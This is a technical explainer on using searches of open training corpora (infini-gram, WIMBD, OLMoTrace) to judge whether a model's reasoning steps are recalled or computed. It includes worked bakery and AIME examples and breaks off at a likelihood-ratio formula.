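# Telling recalled from computed reasoning steps by searching open pretraining corpora

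## Recalled and computed reasoning steps, and what a corpus search can say about them

Large language models are trained on a very large collection of text. Given a problem in arithmetic or logic, a model often writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Some of these steps may be repeated from the training data rather than worked out for the problem. Outsiders cannot check this for most models, because the developers keep the training data private. A few developers publish all of it, so anyone can search it for the text of a reasoning step.

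Consider a bakery that bakes 7 trays of 8 rolls, sells 19 rolls in the morning, and sells the rest in the afternoon for $3 each. How much money does the afternoon bring in? A model might write:

1. The bakery bakes 7 × 8 = 56 rolls.
2. After the morning, 56 − 19 = 37 rolls remain.
3. The afternoon brings in 37 × 3 = 111 dollars.

The model may have recalled these lines or computed them. The product in line 1 appears in every multiplication table, so the model has surely seen it and probably recalls it. But multiplication tables don't mention trays, so recalling the product doesn't explain how the model chose to multiply in this problem. The subtraction in line 2 is less common, though not rare. Line 3 is harder to judge. If the model computes it, the 111 depends on the 37 above it, but if the model has memorized the whole problem and its solution, it could write 111 even after an error in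 line 2.

A recalled step is one the model produces because it learned that text or result for this problem or a near copy of it. A computed step is one the model derives from the problem at hand, and it would change correctly if the problem changed. Suppose we change the problem so that the bakery sells 23 rolls in the morning. A model that computes will write 33 in line 2 and 99 dollars in line 3, while a model that recalls may still write 37 and 111.

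Language models take in and produce text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a digit, though some models treat a short number as one token. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "7 × 8 = 56" is a 5-gram if each number and symbol is one token. Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of broad text. Mid-training continues on a much smaller, selected set. Post-training uses worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct answers.

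The developer of a fully open model releases both the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the complete training data, while an open-weight model comes without the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open release from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. The release also includes the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training.

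### Narrow and broad meanings of memorization

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define memorization. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines it narrowly, as the ability to reproduce a token sequence from training with "near token-exact fidelity", which usually fails once the wording changes more than slightly. The paper separates this from comprehension, a learned association between tokens that survives paraphrase. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are. The link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option, without a chain of steps. The paper defines reasoning as search, in which the model moves through intermediate steps, and both the next step and the stopping point depend on what it has found so far.

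The definition of a recalled step given above is wider than their definition of memorization. A model that learned the bakery solution and restates it in new words has recalled it, but a test for near-exact text would miss this. A model that answers 56 to both "7 × 8" and "eight sevens" shows comprehension by their definition, although most people would say it remembers the answer.

The most common laboratory test is narrower still. As Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, researchers give the model the opening of a passage from its training data, usually 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A corpus search works in the opposite direction, starting from what the model wrote. The test's length is also poorly suited to reasoning steps, since each line of the bakery solution has only a dozen or so tokens.

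Other work uses the word more broadly. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) counts learned frequencies as memorization. Its method scores each token by how far common patterns in the pretraining data drive it, so a token can score high even if the model never saw the problem. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, goes further and does not link the model's performance to any particular text. Riedl estimates how strongly training documents influence a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's performance on a benchmark, then pools the estimates into 576 regions of the corpus, each pairing one topic with one format. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning draw on different regions. When Riedl made the model forget high-influence topics, such as literature for social reasoning, performance on the matching benchmark fell more than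 it did in random comparisons.

That finding shows where an ability comes from, but it cannot serve as a definition of recall. A model also learns subtraction from its training data, so a correctly computed 37 depends on that data just as a repeated 37 does.

### Tokens, steps and whole solutions

Part of the disagreement disappears once the question specifies how much text it covers. In line 1 of the bakery solution, the token "56" is very likely a stored fact, but the step as a whole can still be computed if the model multiplied because the problem describes equal trays. Almost any computed chain contains some recall, just as a person doing long multiplication on paper relies on a memorized times table.

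Conversely, a model can have learned the plan of a solution (multiply, subtract, multiply again) but still have to work out the answer with new numbers. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems much like the bakery one, and another that has seen 10,000. The next question may demand real reasoning from the first model, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern.

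Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out solutions and mark each step as memory or reasoning, then trained smaller models on the marked text. In one example, which asks whether mixed martial arts is wholly original or owes something to the games of the Roman Colosseum, the memory steps give facts about each and a reasoning step compares them. A smaller OpenAI model then judged the labels from their trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Across three datasets, it accepted 89 to 94 percent of the memory labels but only 71 to 78 percent of the reasoning labels.

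So even a judge that only reads the text has trouble with the reasoning steps. More fundamentally, these labels describe whether a step contains a fact or an inference, and a model can recall an inference word for word from a textbook, which would still be labeled "reasoning". Only experiments on the model itself can settle whether small arithmetic facts behave like stored text inside a network.

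### Match or no match, recalled or computed

A corpus search compares the text of a reasoning step with other text, but it does not examine the process that produced the step. The model could have recalled or computed the step whether or not the search finds a match.

Suppose dozens of homework sites carry the bakery problem with its solution, and the model writes line 2 because it learned it from them. The search finds a match, and the step is recalled. People usually have this case in mind when they search.

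But the string "56 − 19 = 37" probably appears in many subtraction worksheets that have nothing to do with bakeries. A model that subtracts correctly will write the same string, because the problem has only one right answer. The search then finds a coincidental match, even though the model computed the step. Ettinger and colleagues had to deal with such matches when they removed benchmark problems from their post-training data. In math datasets, they ignored matching n-grams made up mostly of one-character tokens, since these are typically just symbols.

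Even a long match does not prove that the model used the text. The same team found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their mid-training data. They trained one model with the leaked text and one without it, and the second did better on GSM8K. They repeat an explanation from the developers of another open model, that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

Now suppose the only source is a story in which nineteen of the fifty-six buns are gone by noon and thirty-seven are still on the shelf. The model learned the result from that story and writes it as an equation. An exact search for line 2 returns nothing, even though the step is recalled. A search also misses recalled steps when it covers the wrong data, which is a serious risk with recent models.

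In the final case, the bakery has 83 trays of 947 rolls. The model writes 83 × 947 = 78,601, no training document contains that line, and the product changes correctly whenever the numbers change. The step is computed. The correct response to new numbers supports this verdict, while the empty search rules out only one kind of source. The model may also have recalled 3 × 7 = 21 along the way.

The less likely a match would be without recall, the stronger the evidence it gives for recall. Forty matching tokens of odd phrasing are strong evidence, but a matching short equation is almost none, because a model could easily produce it without recalling it.

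All of this assumes that the model writes out its steps. Nwadike and colleagues argue that written steps are the right place to look, because a single pass through a network has a fixed depth and cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. A model could still do short calculations without writing them down. If it answers the bakery problem with only "111 dollars", one can search for the answer but not for the reasoning. A written chain may also fail to reflect how the model got its answer, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluations to test whether a chain is faithful as well as valid.

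### Models with searchable training data

Only a few model families meet the requirement. Most of the figures below come from Ettinger and colleagues, but those for SmolLM3 and Olmicro come from Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion, from a corpus called the Pile |
| OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 7 and 32 billion | 4.15 and 7.1 trillion |
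| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion |
| Marin (Stanford) | 8 and 32 billion | 12.7 and 6.5 trillion |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| K2-V2 (LLM360) | 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion in pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training and 50 or 100 billion for long documents |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5.1 trillion in pretraining, then 200 billion |

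Pythia, from 2023, has been the standard choice for studies of memorization, and its corpus is small enough to search with little compute, but the models are poorly suited to studies of reasoning. According to Ai2, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and it can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ettinger and colleagues let Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes long reasoning traces, use up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

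Anyone searching the Olmo 3 data also has to choose the right release. Ai2 published both the source pools, with 9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone, and the mixes it trained on, including Dolma 3 Mix for pretraining. A match in the pool may be a document the model never saw. Match counts also differ between the pool and the mix, because Ai2 repeated the best web pages up to seven times in the mix and threw out many of the worst. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the three base-model mixes by name, with 5.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion each for mid-training and long documents.

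### Why pretraining data is not enough

For a model like Olmo 3 Think, a corpus search needs to cover the mid-training data as well as the pretraining mix, even though the pretraining mix holds well over 90 percent of the tokens. After pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 23.5 on Ettinger and colleagues' combined math tests. After mid-training, which added less than 2 percent to the token count, it scored 59.8. A disproportionate share of the text that matters most for math is therefore in the mid-training data.

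Much of the slice resembles what the model later writes. By the team's breakdown, about 19 billion of the 100 billion tokens are synthetic math text and about 8.3 billion are reasoning traces from other models. For one source, the team generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. A step that seems new may therefore have a hundred similar steps in the slice. The long-document stage then draws two thirds of its tokens from the mid-training mix again.

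Post-training adds more text, which Ai2 released as Dolci. The 7-billion-parameter Think model trained twice on about 2.27 million worked examples, most with reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1. Ai2 kept the sixteenfold repetition of problems in the largest math source, so the model saw the same problem with many different solutions. A search that omits this data could easily make a reasoning chain look original when the model is following one of those solutions.

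The next stage trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A member of the Olmo team explains in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) that the preferred answers came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one. It matters which answer a match appears in, because training pushes the model away from the rejected text.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, is hard to study with a corpus search because the model learns from text it writes itself. The dataset supplies problems, the model attempts them, and training rewards the good attempts. Ettinger and colleagues extended this stage from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data to make Olmo 3.1 Think, and the model's score on the 2025 AIME, a hard high-school math competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1. A habit the model learned in this stage may have no source text in any released corpus.

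A corpus search can find the trace from which Olmo learned a step, but it can't show whether the model that wrote the trace, such as QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1, recalled the step or computed it, because those models have open weights but private training data. Most reasoning models allow much less tracing than Olmo does. The Interconnects article mentions suspicions that contamination inflated reinforcement learning results on Qwen models, and argues that open mid-training data will help answer such questions.

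### Releases since Olmo 3

Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, and the 3.1 update followed on 12 December. In March 2026 Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Ai2's news list for August to November 2026 includes new training software and work on Bolmo, a family of fully open models that read bytes instead of tokens, but no new flagship Olmo. A search on Bolmo's output would have to measure matches in bytes.

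The newest release, Olmicro (30 November 2026), is a set of small base models. They need some post-training before they can produce long reasoning traces, and Ai2 reports that this can substantially improve the math of even the smallest ones at little cost. Olmicro is useful here mainly because it includes 1,707 checkpoints along with the training data. If a step matches a training document, a researcher who knows when the model was trained on that document can load an earlier checkpoint and test whether the model could already write the step.

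## How the search tools find matches in trillions of tokens

Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens. Reading all of it to find "56 − 19 = 37" would take far too long, and the next line of the solution would require another full pass. Search tools instead build an index once and use it for every query. Most tools for open training data use some form of suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it.

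### How a suffix array works

Here is a corpus of ten tokens, with each word as one token:

> we bake the rolls and we sell the rolls today

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has ten suffixes. The suffix from position 9 is "rolls today", and the one from position 10 is just "today". In alphabetical order, word by word, they look like this:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
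|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and we sell the rolls today |
| 2 | 2 | bake the rolls and we sell the rolls today |
| 3 | 4 | rolls and we sell the rolls today |
| 4 | 9 | rolls today |
| 5 | 7 | sell the rolls today |
| 6 | 3 | the rolls and we sell the rolls today |
| 7 | 8 | the rolls today |
| 8 | 10 | today |
| 9 | 1 | we bake the rolls and we sell the rolls today |
| 10 | 6 | we sell the rolls today |

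The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 2, 4, 9, 7, 3, 8, 10, 1, 6. The index doesn't need to store the suffixes, because a program can read each one from the corpus using its starting position.

Suppose we want to count "the rolls". All the suffixes that begin with these words sit next to each other in the sorted list, so the program only has to find where that block begins and ends. It uses binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle row and discards the half that cannot contain the phrase. Row 5 begins with "sell", which comes before "the", so the block is in rows 6 to 10. Row 8 begins with "today", which comes after "the rolls", so only rows 6 and 7 remain. Both begin with "the rolls", so the phrase occurs twice, and the array gives its positions as 3 and 8.

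Counting a phrase that occurs a million times takes no longer than counting one that occurs once, because the program doesn't go through the matching rows one by one. Searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds just one more.

### Infini-gram

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) scaled this method to 5 trillion tokens in *Infini-gram*. The tool's lead developer explains in the essay *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) that the project began with a question about memorization. Language models tend to finish a well-known proverb with its usual last word even when instructed to use a different one, and the developer wondered whether this happens more with proverbs that are frequent in the training data. Answering that required counting phrases in a huge corpus, and no convenient tool existed for doing so.

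The traditional way to count n-grams is to make a table of all of them. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the table of 5-grams alone would take 28 terabytes, and the tables grow almost exponentially as n increases. A suffix array takes the same space however long the phrases are. Infini-gram uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the array. Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama, an open corpus of that size, in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index took about 10 terabytes of disk.

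Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The program spends most of this time reading from disk, because the index is too large to fit in a computer's working memory. At each of the 40 or so steps, it reads an entry in the array and then the text at that position, so each search takes about 80 reads. For larger corpora, infini-gram splits the index into parts called shards, searches them in parallel and adds up the counts.

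### The ∞-gram model

Liu and colleagues also used the counts to predict text. An n-gram model estimates the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, by looking up what followed those tokens in the corpus. Such models usually stop at n = 5, but the ∞-gram model has no fixed n and uses the longest context it can find in the corpus.

Let s be the longest run of tokens at the end of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus. The probability that the next token is w is then

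P∞(w | preceding text) = cnt(s w) / cnt(s)

where cnt(s) is the number of times s occurs in the corpus and cnt(s w) is the number of times s occurs with w right after it. The effective n is the length of s plus one. If not even the last token of the preceding text occurs in the corpus, s is empty and cnt(s) is the size of the corpus, so the formula gives the overall frequency of w.

Suppose the preceding text is "they sell the rolls". The bakery corpus doesn't contain "they", so s is "sell the rolls". This occurs once, followed by "today", so "today" gets a probability of 1 and the effective n is 4. A 3-gram model would use only "the rolls", which occurs twice, and would give "and" and "today" a probability of one half each.

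Older n-gram models often shorten the context when the next token has never followed it. The ∞-gram model shortens it only when the context does not appear in the corpus. Its probabilities therefore always add up to 1, but any token that never followed the context it uses gets a probability of zero, even if it would be a sensible continuation.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on human-written documents held out from the Pile, after removing overlapping documents from the training data. The model gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. Where the effective n was 16 or more, the figure was above 75 percent. The model was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

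The ∞-gram model is a useful comparison for reasoning steps because it does no arithmetic. After "56 − 19 =" it predicts 37 if enough worksheets in the corpus contain "56 − 19 = 37". After "83 × 947 =" it will probably find no match, so it falls back on a shorter context such as "947 =" and predicts whatever followed that in the corpus. A language model that reliably gets such products right must be doing more than looking up the longest matching context.

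Short matches were common in the same test. The median effective n was 7, so at a typical point in a document, the last six tokens occurred somewhere in the corpus, even though the document itself did not.

### WIMBD and phrases that are far apart

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes WIMBD, a toolkit used to examine ten corpora with more than 35 terabytes of text. It has two functions, counting and search.

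WIMBD's counting function is meant for surveying an entire corpus, not for looking up a single reasoning step. It splits the corpus among many processors and then combines their results. When there are few enough different items to count, as with web domains or document lengths, it keeps an exact tally for each. There are far too many different 10-grams for this, so it assigns each one to a slot in a table of fixed size. Two 10-grams sometimes share a slot, so the count for a common 10-gram may be too high, though never too low. Finding the most common 10-grams in C4, a web corpus of about 150 billion tokens, took almost nine hours and cost about $83.

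The surveys do help interpret the counts that other tools return. Elazar and colleagues found that over 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. If infini-gram finds a line forty times in the Pile, the matches could all come from copies of a single page. The count still matters for memorization because the model was trained on the line that many times, but it doesn't show that forty people wrote the line independently.

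WIMBD searches with Elasticsearch, a search engine that uses an inverted index. An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. A query can ask for documents that contain all of several phrases, however far apart the phrases are.

Infini-gram can also combine phrases in a query, but only within a limited distance. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, neighboring phrases can be at most 100 tokens apart by default, and the user can raise this limit to 1,000. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the tool checks only a random sample of them, so two common phrases can get a count of zero even though they occur together.

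The distance limit is a problem for reasoning traces. Suppose a training document states the bakery problem, works through it at length and ends with "111 dollars". The phrase "7 trays of 8 rolls" at the top could be several thousand tokens from the answer. Infini-gram can find each phrase separately but cannot match them together at that distance. An inverted index can find documents that contain both, which is much better evidence that the model saw this problem with its solution than either phrase alone.

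Elazar and colleagues used the same idea to look for leaked benchmarks. They chose 82 test sets whose examples have at least two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, and checked whether all parts of an example occur in one document. In RedPajama they found every example of COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning about causes. They found no examples from 67 of the 82 test sets in any of the four corpora they searched. They treat their contamination rates as upper bounds. A long document can contain all parts of an example in unrelated passages, and the longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens.

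WIMBD takes days to index a large corpus, and its search engine has to stay online afterwards. Like infini-gram, it finds only exact matches, so it can miss a text whose formatting differs slightly. For example, two of the ten corpora, S2ORC and peS2o, consist of scientific papers, and peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, but Elazar and colleagues found no document in common when they compared the full texts. Finding a solution that uses different words requires an index based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

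### Infini-gram mini

Suffix arrays are too large for the biggest collections of text. Most pretraining data comes from Common Crawl, a web archive with about a petabyte of text. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that storing a suffix array for the whole archive in the cloud would cost $560,000 a month. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the suffix array with an FM-index, a compressed version that is common in genetics.

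An FM-index keeps only some of the suffix array, here every 32nd entry. It replaces the original text with a column of the characters that come just before each suffix, in the order of the sorted suffixes. With words instead of characters, the column for the bakery corpus would be "rolls, we, the, the, we, bake, sell, rolls", then a marker for the start of the text, then "and". This column contains everything in the text, and the index compresses it by giving frequent characters shorter codes. A program can use the index to step backwards through the text from any row, which lets it work out the missing array entries and rebuild documents when it needs them.

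The finished index is 0.44 times the size of the text, about 7 percent of the size of a full suffix array over the same characters, but it is slower to search. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a string of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. That is fast enough to check one solution by hand, but slow for a study with millions of steps.

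By the time their paper came out in November 2025, Xu and colleagues had indexed 83 terabytes of web text, which took one machine 99 days. They searched the index for benchmark questions, and the highest contamination rate they report is 74.2 percent, for GSM8K.

### The five steps of OLMoTrace

To use infini-gram, one has to know which phrase to look up. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that takes a whole response from a model and picks out the phrases that occur in its training data. It works in five steps:

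1. It finds all the maximal matching spans. These are stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data and are not part of a longer matching stretch. A span cannot begin or end in the middle of a word, and it cannot continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps only the most distinctive spans. For a response of L tokens, it keeps K = ⌈0.05L⌉ of them, or 5 percent of L rounded up.
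3. For each of these spans, it retrieves up to 10 documents that contain it. If there are more, it picks 10 at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and it merges excerpts from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula from search engines, which gives a document a higher score the more words it shares with the query, especially rare ones. The query here is the user's prompt together with the response.

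In the second step, OLMoTrace measures how distinctive each span is by its span unigram probability, which is the product of the unigram probabilities of its tokens. A token's unigram probability is its share of all the tokens in the training data. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the tokens and "rolls" makes up 0.001 percent, then "the rolls" has a span unigram probability of 0.05 × 0.00001, or 5 in 10 million. Long spans and spans with rare words get low values, and OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest values.

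Merging can mislead a reader who looks only at the highlights. Liu (2025) points out in *Going beyond open data* that a merged highlight may not appear as a whole in any single document, because its parts can come from different ones. A highlight can therefore be longer than any match it contains, and readers have to open the documents to measure the match.

### How one search finds the longest match

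Finding the maximal spans is the slowest part. A response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible spans. Each search needs about 80 disk reads in each of the OLMoTrace index's 12 shards, or about 960 in total. Looking up every span would take 97 million reads, or about 20 minutes at 80,000 reads per second. An earlier method by the same developer needed only about two searches per token but ran them one after another, so a response took 18 seconds.

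OLMoTrace finds the longest match from each starting point in the response with a single search. Suppose a model trained on the bakery corpus writes "we bake bread and sell the rolls today". The program starts at the first word and searches for the entire response. The corpus doesn't contain it, but the binary search still ends where the response would belong in the sorted list, between row 8 ("today") and row 9 ("we bake the rolls and we sell the rolls today"). Row 8 shares no opening words with the response, but row 9 shares two, so the longest match from this starting point is "we bake".

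One of the two rows next to the response always shares at least as many opening words with it as any other row does. All the rows that begin with "we bake" form one block, and alphabetical order places the response inside that block or right at its edge. The same holds for any number of opening words, so if some row shares its first ten words with the response, at least one of the two neighboring rows does too. The program therefore never has to try out different lengths.

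The program repeats this search from each remaining word of the response. These searches don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. The longest match from "sell" is "sell the rolls today". The longest from "the" is "the rolls today", which lies inside the match from "sell". To remove matches contained in others, the program goes through them in order and drops any that doesn't end later than the one before it. For this response it keeps "we bake", "and" and "sell the rolls today".

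With one search per token, a response of 450 tokens needs about 432,000 disk reads, or roughly 5 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured a similar time, 4.46 seconds per response for the first three steps, when they traced 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens. The index covered all the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, with 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Only 34 billion of these tokens come from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training.

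By the same arithmetic, a reasoning trace of 32,768 tokens, the most that Olmo 3 Think could write in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, would take over six minutes.

### How relevant the documents are

A phrase can match a document about a different subject. If a model writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", the matching training document may be about someone else. OLMoTrace ranks the documents it retrieves to place such matches lower.

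To test this, Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate documents from the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.90 on average, and the top five scored 1.43. GPT-4o gave the same documents slightly lower scores, 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73. After the team used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the settings, the final version scored 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

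These scores measure whether a document is on the same topic as the response, not whether the model learned anything from it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response.

Sometimes the content of a match is better evidence that the model learned from it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's responses to users gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data stops in December 2022. Liu reports that OLMoTrace found post-training examples with the same false date, and that Ai2 then removed such statements from the data for the 32-billion-parameter model. A model has no obvious way to arrive at this particular wrong date on its own, so the examples are a likely source. An unusual error that appears in both a reasoning step and its match would be good evidence for the same reason.

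### What this means for reasoning text

OLMoTrace was designed for ordinary chat, and some of its rules suit worked solutions poorly. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* reports that the developers stopped spans at the end of a sentence or paragraph because longer ones "look weird". But worked solutions often put each step on its own line, so OLMoTrace can match single steps but never two in a row. This hides some of the best evidence for recall, because a sequence of steps can be uncommon even when each step is common, as with "7 × 8 = 56", "56 − 19 = 37" and "37 × 3 = 111". Users can partly make up for this by checking whether several highlights lead to the same document. They can also search with infini-gram directly and include the line breaks in the query.

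The filter in the second step favors rare words, while digits and mathematical symbols are among the most frequent tokens. Suppose each token in "56 − 19 = 37" makes up one hundredth of the training data. If every digit is a token, the line has eight tokens (leaving out the spaces), and its span unigram probability is 10⁻¹⁶. A phrase of four words that each make up a millionth of the data has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so it ranks ahead of the equation. The filter keeps 23 spans in a response of 458 tokens, so a few names and technical terms can easily displace the equations. Long formulas may still get through, as a binomial calculation did in one of the team's examples.

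This filter is probably a good rule for most users, since matches for short equations are often coincidental. The team also tried keeping the longest spans, but the documents were less relevant. Because of the filter, a reasoning step without a highlight may still be in the training data. To get every match, a researcher would have to run the search's first step without the filter, which is possible because Ai2 has released the core code.

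Numbers cause a further problem, because infini-gram matches whole tokens and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) differ in how they split numbers. The Llama 2 tokenizer, which most of the public indexes use, makes every digit a separate token, so a search for "37 × 3" also counts "37 × 31" and "37 × 300". One can correct for this by searching for the same string with each of the ten digits added to the end and subtracting those counts. The GPT-2 tokenizer stores many multi-digit numbers as one token, so a search for "3" doesn't count "31", but a search can miss a number that the tokenizer split differently in the corpus.

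The tokenizer also affects how many tokens a match contains. The line "83 × 947 = 78,601" has at least 13 tokens if each digit is a separate token, but 7 if a token can hold up to three digits. A rule that counts ten matching tokens as recall would flag this line in one index but not the other, so researchers need to report their tokenizer along with their threshold.

Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* documentation describes a search over characters instead of tokens, which needs no tokenizer. But a search for "37 × 3" then also finds "137 × 31", so each match needs checking for extra digits on either side. Any exact search treats "7 × 8" and "7*8" as different strings, so it is worth trying several notations before deciding that a step is missing from the data.

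### Which indexes exist for Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 data still has no public index that a program can query. Infini-gram lists 13 public indexes, which cover the full training data of two OLMo 2 models and one OLMoE model, as well as older corpora such as Dolma 1.7, RedPajama, C4 and the Pile. Infini-gram mini lists ten, with Common Crawl data from January to July 2025, the web corpus DCLM and the Pile. A match in one of the crawls shows that a text was on the web in 2025, but not that Olmo 3 was trained on it. The ten corpora in the WIMBD paper are all older than Olmo 3.

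This gap has already limited at least one study. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (March 2026), Chen, Han and Miyao compared memorization in 20 models from six families, including Olmo 3. They used infini-gram to study how frequent the tokens in memorized passages are, but noted that it has no query interface for the Olmo 3 models.

OLMoTrace works with Olmo 3 through the Ai2 Playground, a website where people can chat with the models. Ettinger and colleagues suggest asking Olmo 3 Think a question there and tracing parts of the answer. This suits single responses, but not testing thousands of steps. In November 2025, the blogger Simon Willison tried it on a response about himself that contained several false claims. None of the documents it returned looked relevant, and Willison concluded that the tool had merely matched phrases.

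For a larger study, the practical option is to download the data, all of which Ai2 has released, and index it. At 7 bytes per token, an infini-gram index of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Dolma 3 Mix would take about 41 terabytes. Building it would take eight or nine days on a machine with 128 processors, judging by the time RedPajama took. The 100 billion tokens of mid-training data would need only about 0.7 terabytes and a few hours. That data is a sensible place to start, along with the post-training examples, because it contains so much of the math.

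Infini-gram stores each token in 2 bytes, so it accepts only tokenizers with a vocabulary of at most 65,535 tokens. Many recent models have larger vocabularies, so the index of their data has to use a different tokenizer than the models do.

Counts from such an index would also reflect how Ai2 prepared the data. Identical passages sit next to each other in a suffix array, which makes them easy to find, and the developer of infini-gram used this to remove repeated text from the web data for Olmo 3. According to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, the program searched for repeats of 500 characters, kept one copy of each, and cut the data from 10 trillion to 8.5 trillion tokens. A long worked solution that appears on hundreds of websites may therefore have a very low count in Dolma 3, while a short equation of well under 500 characters would keep most of its copies.

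## Verbatim matches in reasoning text, and how many are coincidence

Verbatim matches for a reasoning trace are easy to find with a working index, but it is much harder to tell which of them come from recall. An example from Liu and colleagues, who developed OLMoTrace, shows the difficulty. An OLMo model correctly solved Problem 4 of the 2024 AIME I, and they report that one step of its solution, calculating that 10 choose 4 is 210, appears verbatim in the post-training data.

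### The AIME problem, worked through

In the problem, Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four numbers from the same ten. Jen wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up, and the grand prize if all four do. Contestants find the probability that Jen won the grand prize given that she won a prize, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n as their answer.

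"10 choose 4" is the number of ways to pick four things out of ten when the order doesn't matter. It equals 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210, where 10! means 10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1. The lottery therefore has 210 possible draws. These are the ones that win Jen a prize:

- All four of her numbers come up in 1 draw.
- Exactly three come up in 4 × 6 = 24 draws. There are 4 ways to choose which three, and the other number is one of the 6 she didn't pick.
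- Exactly two come up in 6 × 15 = 90 draws. There are 6 ways to choose two of her numbers and 15 ways to choose two of the others.

That makes 1 + 24 + 90 = 115 winning draws. The probability is (1/210) ÷ (115/210) = 1/115, so the answer is 1 + 115 = 116.

Anyone who correctly counts the possible draws will get 210. A solver can skip this step because the 210 cancels, but most people write it because the usual formula for conditional probability starts from the probability of each event. Others need it because they count the losing draws and subtract: 15 + 80 = 95, and 210 − 95 = 115. The same calculation comes up whenever a textbook picks a committee of four from a group of ten, so a large collection of math text very likely contains it. The match is therefore very weak evidence that the model recalled this step, and no evidence that it recalled a solution to this problem.

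The match is about 40 characters long, which makes it look like stronger evidence of recall than it is. The model wrote 10 choose 4 as a factorial formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and once a solver chooses that form, there is only one correct way to finish the line.

A match for the whole solution, with the steps in the same order, would be much stronger evidence. A solver can start with the draws where all four numbers come up or with those where two do. They can count winning draws or losing ones, include the 210 or leave it out, and explain each case in many ways. If a solution involves ten such choices, each with two equally likely options, two people working independently would make all the same choices about once in 1,024 tries (2¹⁰).

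A coincidental match also becomes more likely as the corpus holds more solutions to the same problem. If it holds 200 different solutions to Jen's problem, the chance that a new solution agrees with at least one of them could be as high as one in five. This is a concern with Olmo 3, because Ai2 deliberately kept many solutions to the same problems in the post-training data.

### The likelihood ratio

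We can express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio, which compares how often recalled text has a match with how often computed text does:

likelihood ratio = P(match | recalled) / P(match | computed)

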